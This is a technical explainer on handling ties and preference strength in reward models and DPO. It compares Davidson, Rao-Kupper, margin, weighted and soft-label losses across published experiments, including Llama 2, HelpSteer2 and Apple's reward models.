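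Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, prove the same result for Elo ratings, the system Arpad Elo devised for chess in the late 1950s. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score (1, ½ or 0) and the expected score. This rule counts a draw as half a win but gives it no probability. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that the updates are steps towards the maximum-likelihood ratings for the two-judge model.

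The half-win rule therefore implicitly assumes that evenly matched responses tie half the time. If the real rate is different, the rule will predict ties incorrectly, but its fitted gaps may still be useful. For each pair, the half-win loss is lowest when σ(fitted gap) equals the share of wins plus half the share of ties. A developer can read the gap as the log-odds of that score without assuming anything about two judges.

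### The objection to Davidson

The chess example also shows an awkward property of Davidson's model. For two players in isolation, the model estimates the ratio of their strengths from wins and losses alone, however many games they drew. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) discusses this objection, which the statistician H. A. David raised.

Edwards compares two matches with the same score. In one, a player wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none. In the other, the player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, which also gives 48 points to 24, counting each draw as half a win. Davidson's model estimates a strength ratio of 2 in the first match and 4 in the second, or reward gaps of 0.69 and 1.39. The match with 32 draws gets the larger gap, even though many draws ought to suggest that the players are close in strength.

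The objection is weaker for preference data, where one value of ν usually covers a whole dataset. Suppose 100 annotators judge two pairs. In one pair, 80 choose A and 20 choose B. In the other, 20 choose A, 5 choose B and 75 declare a tie. The odds of A against B are 4 to 1 in both. If each pair had its own ν, Davidson's model would give both a gap of 1.39, the same as dropping the ties. With ν fixed at 2 for both, the gaps are 2.77 and 0.60, so the ties pull the second gap down.

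Edwards recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating how often draws occur. This agrees with the half-win method that Mark Glickman proposed for ratings in 1999. Edwards doesn't adopt Rao-Kupper, partly because it sometimes fails to rank players in the order of their scores in a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, whereas Davidson's model always does.

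Both models also apply a single tie parameter to every pair, which fails on the polarised pair from the previous section. Every annotator has a strong preference there, so none would declare a tie, but with the pair's gap of 0.41 and the parameters in the table above, both models predict that nearly half would. Annotators may declare few ties because one response is much better or because they disagree strongly about which is better, and a single gap can't distinguish these cases.

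### Ties on leaderboards

A leaderboard of language models resembles a chess tournament more than a reward-model dataset does, because it compares the same two models many times. These repeated comparisons make it easy to check the half-win rule's implicit assumption.

On the international chess federation's rating scale, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%. Under the two-judge model, 46% of games between two such players are draws. Guo and colleagues found a much lower tie rate, 29.4%, in Chatbot Arena conversations. If every comparison had the same rating gap, that gap would have to be about 265 points to produce so few ties, and the weaker model would win only 3% of the comparisons. Unless most of the comparisons were that lopsided, people declared fewer ties than the half-win rule implies.

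The ranking can still be reliable despite this, because half wins fit the average score. Forecasts of individual outcomes are affected more, because they will include too many ties. To correct this, Szczecinski and Djebbi propose κ-Elo, an update rule as simple as Elo's with a parameter for the frequency of draws.

A tie between two language models may not mean what a draw means in chess. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, almost any two models will tie, so the result is little evidence that they are equally strong. Counting the tie as half a win for each still moves their ratings closer together. A tie parameter that varied with the prompt would handle this better than a single one for the whole leaderboard.

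### DPO with ties: translation and summaries

The most detailed test of tie models in language-model training comes from Chen and colleagues, who replaced the Bradley-Terry probability in DPO with the Rao-Kupper probabilities in one method (DPO-RK) and the Davidson probabilities in another (DPO-D). Both methods keep DPO's reward gap, the difference of scaled log-ratios. The loss uses the win probability for pairs with a clear winner and the tie probability for tied pairs. They set both tie parameters so that responses with equal rewards tie half the time, and did not tune them.

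The researchers constructed ties because they had no dataset with human tie labels. For translation, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced 32 translations of each source sentence. BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference, ranked them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. If a method needed a winner in a tied pair, the translation with the higher score counted as the winner. The Chinese–English dataset had about 16,000 pairs and the French–English one about 800, with equal numbers of clear and tied pairs in each.

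For summarisation they used Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, and TL;DR, a dataset in which people chose between two summaries. TL;DR has no ties either, so they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the data and computed its reward gap for every pair. They then relabelled the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie, which produced about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the data.

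They compared DPO on clear pairs only, DPO on all pairs with forced winners, and DPO-RK and DPO-D on all pairs. They ran each with several values of the penalty strength β and measured the KL divergence, which shows how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the reference model's. A good score at a low divergence is desirable, because a model that has moved far has often learned to exploit the metric.

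The table gives each method's best score and the lowest KL divergence at which the method reached it. It leaves out one Chinese–English run on clear pairs, which scored 67.7 by producing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT (KL) | French–English, BLEURT (KL) | Summaries, win rate (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
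| DPO, forced winners | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| DPO-RK | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| DPO-D | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Forcing a winner in tied pairs lowered the BLEURT score by half a point in Chinese–English translation and by almost nothing in French–English. In summarisation it lowered the win rate by two percentage points, which is within the noise, since a win rate near 70% on 256 summaries has a standard error of almost three points. DPO-RK's best win rate was below that of DPO with forced winners.

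The tie models do better at roughly the same KL divergence. At a divergence of about 12, DPO-RK and DPO-D won 68.0% and 67.6% of the summary comparisons. DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% at a divergence of 10 and 62.5% at 27, and DPO with forced winners won 57.4% at 17. In Chinese–English, the tie models matched the best clear-pair score at less than half the divergence. That advantage might shrink with more tuning, because the clear-pair runs still had their best score at the largest β the researchers tried.

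The French–English results support the tie models less than their BLEURT scores suggest. DPO-RK scored 76.6 on BLEURT, but its translations were 20% too long. It scored 85.7 on COMET, another automatic metric, while DPO trained on clear pairs scored 86.5. The training pairs were also selected by BLEURT score, so BLEURT was not an independent measure of quality.

Training on ties kept the models close to the reference even in ordinary DPO, because the ideal reward gap for an evenly split pair is zero. In DPO, a zero gap means that the policy favours one response over the other exactly as much as the reference does.

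### What the Davidson runs tested

DPO-D with these settings is equivalent to the half-win rule, apart from a doubling of the loss. The researchers set ν to 1, which is 2 in the notation used here. At that value, Davidson's loss is twice the half-win loss at half the gap, apart from a constant. Halving the gap in DPO is the same as halving β, so DPO-D with β = 0.1 is ordinary DPO with β = 0.05, a soft label of 0.5 for ties, and a doubled loss. The doubling should matter little, because RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

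Performance dropped with ordinary DPO because it forced a winner in tied pairs. The drop is not evidence against half wins, which did about as well as Rao-Kupper in translation and reached a higher best win rate in summarisation. A team that already has DPO code could get most of the benefit by changing one target value.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the translation models could tell ties from clear preferences. They collected 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from sentences outside the training data, and used the reward gaps to classify each pair. With β = 0.1 and the Rao-Kupper rule, DPO trained on clear pairs recognised only 33.1% of the ties, while DPO-RK recognised 71.7%. DPO-RK was less accurate on clear pairs (74.5% against 87.1%) but more accurate overall (73.1% against 60.1%). DPO-D reached 73.8% overall with the Davidson rule.

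The reward gaps explain the difference. After DPO on clear pairs, the gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model was almost certain which translation was better even in pairs constructed to be nearly equal. The standard deviation was 1.3 after DPO-RK and 2.0 after DPO-D. Dropping ties may leave the gap unbiased in theory, but it also removes the examples from which a network could learn to give close pairs small gaps.

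The researchers also checked whether the relabelled summary pairs were really ties by reversing the winner in all of them. The win rate of DPO with forced winners then rose from 58.6% to 60.9%. The reversal should have lowered the win rate if the original direction had carried much information.

### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues tested the Rao-Kupper model in DPO, calling it the Bradley-Terry model with ties and the resulting method TDPO. They used Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to label whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Both shares are far below the rates at which people declare ties in Chatbot Arena.

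Ties were so rare that training on the whole dataset would have shown almost nothing, so the researchers built smaller training sets with different proportions of ties. They trained Pythia-2.8B on each set with DPO and with TDPO. Of the two language models, Llama and Qwen, one labelled the ties and the other judged the answers. TDPO's win rate against DPO rose with the proportion of ties. With Llama as labeller and Qwen as judge, it stayed above 50% once ties made up more than a fifth of the data. TDPO's advantage was largest when the training set contained only ties.

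In that last result, TDPO beat DPO without learning anything from the ties. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every reward gap is zero. The tie loss is already at its minimum there, so a model trained only on ties never changes. The comparison was therefore between the untrained starting model and one that DPO had trained on arbitrary winners, and it confirms that forcing a winner does harm.

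The paper also includes a simulation with a known reward function. The Rao-Kupper model's estimates of the reward gaps were closer to the true values than those from a Bradley-Terry model fitted with each tie assigned a random winner, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

For datasets without tie labels, Liu and colleagues propose correcting the shrinkage inside the loss. A model with 160 million parameters predicted held-out preferences with 53.3% accuracy after ordinary DPO and 60.4% after DPO with the correction at θ = 5. With Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version won 55.8% of the decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

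The algorithm as printed, however, seems to correct in the wrong direction. It subtracts the bias from the network's reward gap before computing the Bradley-Terry loss. The bias is negative when A is better, so subtracting it makes the gap inside the loss larger, and a smaller reward gap then fits the same labels. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, ordinary training gives a fitted gap of 0.77, and the printed correction gives about 0.58. The gains in accuracy may be real, but a better estimate of the gap probably doesn't explain them.

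### TODO, and gains without any ties

Guo and colleagues used the same Rao-Kupper loss with larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, in a method called TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization). They drew training sets from UltraFeedback in which 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. Every set had 20,000 pairs, so ties replaced clear pairs. The baseline was again DPO with forced winners.

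The main results use α = 0.5, which makes ties fairly rare. Equal responses tie with a probability of only 24%, and a tie is not the most likely outcome at any gap, because that requires an α above ln 2 (about 0.69).

The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Share of ties in training | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
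|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO is ahead in every row, but its largest lead, 4.78 points, comes from a training set with no ties. In that case the tie part of the loss is never active, and TODO is DPO with a fixed margin of 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the threshold absorbs noise in the labels. Variation between training runs is another possible explanation. In the Mistral column, replacing a tenth of the clear pairs with ties and forced winners raised DPO's average by more than four points, which is hard to explain any other way. With Llama 3 the differences are all below one point, and the model scored 71.06 before any preference training.

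Accuracy on held-out preferences is a more direct test. The team also trained Mistral on human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, once without ties and once with 17% ties. In the main comparison, ties raised TODO's accuracy on this data from 76.80% to 78.47% and lowered DPO's from 77.47% to 76.33%. The TODO figures match the appendix results for α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, ties raised TODO's accuracy only from 77.53% to 77.87%. On UltraFeedback, TODO's accuracy fell slightly at both values of α when ties replaced clear pairs.

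The choice of α, a threshold the half-win rule doesn't need, can also affect whether training works. Settings from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar accuracy, but one of the four Mistral runs diverged at 0.8, and three of them did at 1.2. Chen and colleagues trained DPO-RK at α = 1.10 without reporting divergence, so the safe range probably depends on β, the learning rate and the data.

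## Margins and weights added to the binary loss

In the Rao-Kupper model, a win for A has the loss −log σ(d − α), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with a threshold α subtracted from the reward gap d. The same loss can represent degrees of strength if the number subtracted depends on the label, and Meta trained the Llama 2 reward models this way. NVIDIA's researchers tried multiplying the loss by a weight instead. Either change takes about one line of code.

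### Two changes to the loss

Let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The margin loss subtracts a margin m from this gap:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to score two responses further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference between them. They tried two sets of values for the margin m. The larger set uses 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The smaller set divides these values by three.

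The weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues call scaled Bradley-Terry, puts the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −w log σ(d)

Here w is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better".

The slope of the margin loss is −(1 − σ(d − m)), and the slope of the weighted loss is −w(1 − σ(d)). Both are negative at every gap, so training always increases the gap. The table gives the size of each slope at two gaps and treats "significantly better" and "much better" as the same grade.

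| Label | Margin loss, d = 0 | Margin loss, d = 3 | Weighted loss, d = 0 | Weighted loss, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Better | 0.88 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Slightly better | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0.50 | 0.05 | not used | not used |

Neither a margin nor a weight keeps a weak pair's gap small. A margin of 1 doesn't hold the gap near 1, because a "slightly better" pair still gets a push of 0.5 at d = 1, and the push stays positive however large the gap becomes. At every gap, this push is stronger than the one from the plain Bradley-Terry loss, whose push is given in the bottom row of the margin columns. With a weight of 1, a "slightly better" pair gets exactly the plain loss.

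Both losses change the size of the gradient from strong pairs relative to weak ones. In the weighted loss, that ratio is fixed at 3 to 1. In the margin loss, it grows during training, because once the gap d is well above the margin m, 1 − σ(d − m) is close to e^m × e^(−d). The margin then acts like a weight of e^m, which is about 20 for "significantly better", 7.4 for "better" and 2.7 for "slightly better".

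### One strong label as three votes

With a weight of 3, the loss for one "much better" label equals the loss for three independent annotators who all chose A, because −3 log σ(d) = −log[σ(d) × σ(d) × σ(d)]. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the weighting as sampling the strong pairs repeatedly.

Whether a strong label should count as three votes depends on what the label means. If annotators are reporting confidence and make independent errors, the best weight for a vote is the log-odds that it is right. The Llama 2 reward model's accuracy on each grade, given earlier, can serve as an estimate of how often the labels are right. Those accuracies give log-odds of 0.40 for "slightly better", 0.70 for "better" and 1.33 for "significantly better", a ratio of about 1 : 1.8 : 3.4, which is close to weights of 1, 2 and 3. This is only a rough check, because the model's errors lower all three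 figures and the NVIDIA annotators used a different scale.

The votes are not independent, though. An annotator who labels every preferred response "much better" has three times the influence of one who labels every preferred response "slightly better", and the first annotator's mistakes also count three times as much.

When annotators disagree, both losses are minimized at a finite gap. The next table compares them on pairs with different mixtures of labels, using 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better" as both the margin and the weight.

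| Labels on the pair | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% "A slightly better" | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |
| 60% "A slightly", 40% "B slightly" | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 60% "A significantly", 40% "B significantly" | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 |
| 60% "A slightly", 40% "B significantly" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

Neither adjustment helps with the consensus pair from earlier, shown in the top row. For the polarised pair in the third row, weights don't change the gap, because they multiply both sides equally. Margins raise the gap to 2.32, which better reflects how much the annotators care but no longer matches their choices. A Bradley-Terry gap of 2.32 would mean that 91% of people choose A, when only 60% do.

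In the bottom row, weighting reverses the preference. The 40% with strong preferences outweigh the 60% with weak ones, so B gets the higher reward. This may be the desired result if the labels measure intensity of preference, but not if annotators merely use the scale differently.

### Margins don't give probabilities

The plain Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. The margin loss looks similar, so it is natural to read σ(d − m) as the probability of the label with margin m. Llama 2's form has eight possible labels, four degrees in each direction. At a gap of 1 in favour of A, the implied probabilities are:

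| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| B preferred | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

An annotator gives exactly one of these labels, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to about 2.07. The total rises with the gap, from 1.87 at d = 0 towards 4.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, interpret σ(d − m) the way Rao and Kupper did, as the probability that the reward gap d plus logistic noise exceeds m.

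This reading explains why the total is too large. A noisy difference of 3.5 exceeds 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it counts towards all four labels. To describe "slightly better" properly, the model would also need an upper limit, as in the ordered-threshold model, where the difference might have to fall between 1 and 2.

Dividing each value by the total would produce real probabilities and change the effect of weak labels on training. The probability of "A slightly better" would peak at a gap of about 2.3 and then fall, so training on that label would reduce larger gaps. The margin loss omits this division, so nothing in it keeps a weak pair's gap small. Even with the division, the model would be odd, because it would make all four degrees of preference for A equally likely at very large gaps.

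### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Touvron and colleagues compared the two sets of margins with the plain loss on held-out helpfulness data. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
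| Small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains are small, and the largest is on "significantly better" pairs, where a reward model's mistakes probably matter most. Tripling the margins raised accuracy on those pairs by 0.3 points and lowered it by 0.7 points on the weakest pairs. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set has at most about 14,000 pairs and an average accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The overall gain of half a point is therefore about one standard error, although the comparison is more precise than this standard error implies because all three models were tested on the same pairs.

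Margins also made the scores themselves more extreme. When Touvron and colleagues plotted the rewards of the test responses, the scores from models trained with margins split into a high group and a low group, and larger margins made the split sharper. The slopes would lead us to expect this, since the loss on a "significantly better" pair keeps pushing the two scores apart strongly until their gap is well past 3. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, which they used to train the chat model, can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards, and they recommend more work on calibration.

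Meta then dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the reward model has the same training objective as Llama 2's without the margin term, "as we observe diminishing improvements after data scaling". It gives no figures for this, so we can't tell whether the benefit disappeared or just became too small to justify keeping the term.

One plausible reason is that a network can learn without a margin that certain differences between responses matter more, if it has enough consistent labels about them, so the margin helps most when such examples are scarce.

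The Llama team still used strength labels, however. Annotators graded every preference on a four-level scale, and the team discarded everything below "better" from the reward model's training data, as it did for DPO. In effect, this gives the four grades weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A margin would also make less difference after filtering, because only two of the four grades remain. The team also added a stronger kind of comparison by asking annotators to improve some of the chosen responses. Those prompts have three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

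### The comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on a much smaller dataset of 6,766 training pairs. They started every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used margins and weights of 3, 2 and 1. They also trained regression models, using squared error as the loss, to predict the ratings that the same annotators gave to individual responses. One predicted ratings for five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and another predicted only helpfulness.

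The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category scores. In the lower group, training began from the helpfulness regression model.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
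| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| *After regression:* plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| *After regression:* margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| *After regression:* weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Weighting beat the plain loss by 1.2 points from the ordinary starting point and by 1.0 after regression. Adding a margin matched the plain loss in one case and beat it by 0.3 points in the other. Wang and colleagues think weighting works better because it uses preference strength without requiring the gap to reach a fixed size.

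A score near 92% on this many pairs has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the advantage of weighting is only suggestive. It is more believable because the ranking was the same at both starting points. The methods differ more within categories than in their average scores. With the ordinary starting point, the margin gained about four points on safety but lost three on reasoning, so a different mix of test questions could have changed the result.

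Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0 and weighted Bradley-Terry 92.7, effectively a tie. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters less than using all the information in the labels. The best results came from combining the two. Weighted training raised the helpfulness regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while plain training lowered it slightly and margin training left it unchanged. They then scaled up the change that weighted training had made to the regression model's parameters by a factor of 1.52. This raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. They found that factor through a search, so the last 0.4 points are partly due to tuning.

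### Offsets in DPO

Both changes carry over to DPO, where the reward gap is β times a difference of log-ratios. The effect of a given margin therefore depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the gap reaches a margin of 1 only when the log-ratios differ by 10. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must then be about 22,000 times higher under the policy than under the reference model.

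Wang and colleagues tried all three losses in DPO and found little difference. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the plain version scored 8.66, the margin version 8.58 and the weighted version 8.74. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates against a fixed opponent, they scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% in the same order, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The margin run used a KL penalty of 0.001. If that is DPO's β, the reward gap stayed tiny compared with the margins, so adding the margins had little more effect than multiplying the losses by weights in the ratio 1.3 : 1.2 : 1.

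Amini and colleagues developed the margin version further under the name ODPO, for DPO with an offset. Their offset can vary continuously:

offset = α f(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

Here f is an increasing function and α scales the offset. With α = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. The scores can come from people, a reward model or an automatic measure such as a toxicity classifier. The offset can be negative, which weakens the gradient on a pair but doesn't reverse its direction.

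One experiment used DPO and ODPO to train many versions of GPT2-Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the scores. The best trade-offs were the runs that no other run beat on both average reward and closeness to the starting model. ODPO produced all of them with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a similar experiment on avoiding toxic text, its share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000.

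These results show that accurate information about strength can help, but the test favoured ODPO. The classifier that measured success also set the offsets, so ODPO used the exact size of each difference in the final metric, while DPO used only the direction. Human grades are much noisier. The experiment closest to ordinary annotation used people's quality ratings of summaries to set the offsets, and ODPO won more often than DPO against human-written summaries on average.

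### Margins inferred from comparisons of preferences

Offsets and fixed margins both need someone to assign a number to the strength of a preference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead showing an annotator two preferences, such as A over B for one prompt and C over D for another, and asking which is stronger. An annotator who calls everything "significantly better" can still make this comparison. The idea comes from MACBETH, a method in decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from judgments about differences.

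If the preference for A over B is the stronger one, then r(A) − r(B) should exceed r(C) − r(D). The model's current gap for the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(gap of stronger pair − gap of weaker pair)

Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number at each step, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The DPO version, DPO-PoP, also keeps the margin between 0 and 10 and computes it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because quickly changing margins made training unstable.

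Suppose the stronger pair has a gap of 0.4 and the weaker one has a gap of 1.5. The push on the stronger pair is σ(1.1), or 0.75, compared with 0.40 under the plain loss. The weaker pair gets no push from this comparison. Its gap rises only when it is the stronger pair in another comparison. Weak pairs therefore get less upward push, but the loss never lowers their gaps.

Chittepu and colleagues ran their tests without human annotators, using the existing score differences in UltraFeedback to decide which preference was stronger. They built the comparisons in two ways. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger member of a pair. Iterative sampling compares each preference with two weaker ones, so weak preferences are the stronger member as often as strong ones.

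The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. The win rates are against plain DPO and are based on scores from UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | not applicable | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
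| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

DPO-PoP with random sampling has the best RewardBench score and win rates, but its win rate beats that of margins taken directly from the scores by only about one point. Part of the gain over DPO may not come from strength information, since a constant margin of 1, which uses none, won 54.9% of comparisons. Margins produced better language models than weights here, unlike in the NVIDIA experiments.

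A more realistic test took its comparisons from GPT-4.1-mini and used 5,000 preferences for training. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, and training with margins from the scores won 56.9%. On RewardBench, all the methods scored between 73.0 and 73.8. Weighting had the highest held-out accuracy, 64.0%, and its reward gaps correlated best with the original score differences, at 0.15.

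Better information about strength does not explain the 80% accuracy of iterative sampling. When Chittepu and colleagues randomly swapped the stronger and weaker preference in up to half of the comparisons, its accuracy rose slightly. In another test, where close comparisons were more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, each label had at most about a 65% chance of being right, given UltraFeedback's ten-point scale. They suggest that noise stops the model from overfitting to weak preferences. In the first test, however, the win rate of random sampling fell as the labels got worse, as one would hope.

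DPO-PoP's reported advantage on small datasets also depends on the amount of training. With 7,500 preferences, margins from the scores beat plain DPO 60% of the time. DPO-PoP beat it 57% of the time when trained on one comparison per preference, and up to 77% when trained on four, or 30,000 examples. On the full dataset, Chittepu and colleagues gave the other methods a second pass over the data, and none of them reached DPO-PoP's win rate.

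Other researchers take the margin from a model instead of an annotator. Chittepu and colleagues describe one method that uses the average reward gap in each training batch and another that averages the gap over several reward models. Neither method needs strength labels, but any mistakes in the models carry over into the margins.

### Why developers still use them

Adding a margin or a weight leaves the rest of the training process unchanged. The reward model still gives each response one number and has no extra parameters to learn. A developer can easily test either change and later remove it, as Meta did with the margin.

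The lack of a probability model matters little when the reward model only has to pick the best of several responses. Weights have a better statistical basis than margins, since the fitted gap is still the log-odds of a vote in which strong labels count for more. Afsharrad and colleagues object to choosing margins and weights by hand, but they claim only that their own learned thresholds are competitive with or better than such losses.

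For a reward model, weights are safer to try first than margins. They did better on HelpSteer2-Preference, they don't depend on the scale of the rewards, and a weight of 1 keeps the plain loss for weak pairs. If the gaps of weak pairs need to stay small, the developer has to use a different kind of loss, such as IPO, a relative of DPO. IPO uses a squared error to pull each gap towards a fixed target from above and below.

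## Strength labels read as probabilities

The Bradley-Terry loss can also pull a gap towards a target from both sides, as long as the label is a probability below 1. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describe a reward model that Apple trained this way. Apple's annotators chose the better of two responses and graded the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". The researchers assigned each grade a target probability p and used the soft-label loss

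loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

where d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The formula is the same as the average loss over many annotators, except that p is now a number picked by the developer instead of the share of people who chose A. As before, the slope is σ(d) − p and the loss is lowest at d = log(p/(1 − p)).

### A target gap for each grade

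The table gives Apple's probabilities, the gaps they imply, and the push on the gap at two points in training. A negative push makes the gap smaller.

| Grade | Target probability | Target gap | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

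At the start of training, when most gaps are near zero, soft labels act much like weights, since the strongest grade gets three times the push of the weakest. But later in training, the soft label for a "slightly better" pair pulls a gap of 3 back towards 1.10, whereas a margin of 1 would still push it up.

The top grade also has a target, which is a problem because "significantly better" has no upper limit. Suppose that annotators call A significantly better than B, B significantly better than C, and A significantly better than C. The loss for each pair is lowest at a gap of 2.94, but the gap between A and C has to be the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are 2.31 each and the large one is 4.62. Training therefore keeps the two smaller gaps below 2.94 to limit A's lead over C, even though no annotator judged that lead too large.

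The size of reward gaps mattered in Apple's reinforcement learning because the update for a response depends on how far its reward lies above or below the mean reward of other responses to the same prompt. If a few gaps are huge, they dominate these updates.

Gunter and colleagues report that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but they give no figures. Their reward model also had four extra outputs trained to predict annotators' separate grades for instruction following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness. Apple's next technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a similar reward model with a preference loss and separate grades. That model probably kept the soft labels, though the report's description doesn't mention them.

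### Counted shares and assigned probabilities

In other papers, a soft label is often the observed fraction of people who chose a response. If seven out of ten people choose A, the label 0.7 needs no further justification. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also trains on observed fractions, but uses a squared error in place of the logarithms and aims to reproduce disagreement instead of treating it as noise.

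A good argument for such labels is that a model may fail to recover the true choice probabilities if it sees each pair only once, with a hard label, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. A counted share supplies the missing information directly.

Apple's developers, by contrast, chose the value 0.75 themselves. When one annotator wrote "slightly better", they treated the label as a 75% chance of preferring that response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, obtained from votes or from scores given by an AI system. Apple's targets fit this definition only if they are roughly right. Gunter and colleagues describe them as hyperparameters, which are settings a developer chooses before training, and Afsharrad and colleagues call the assignment arbitrary.

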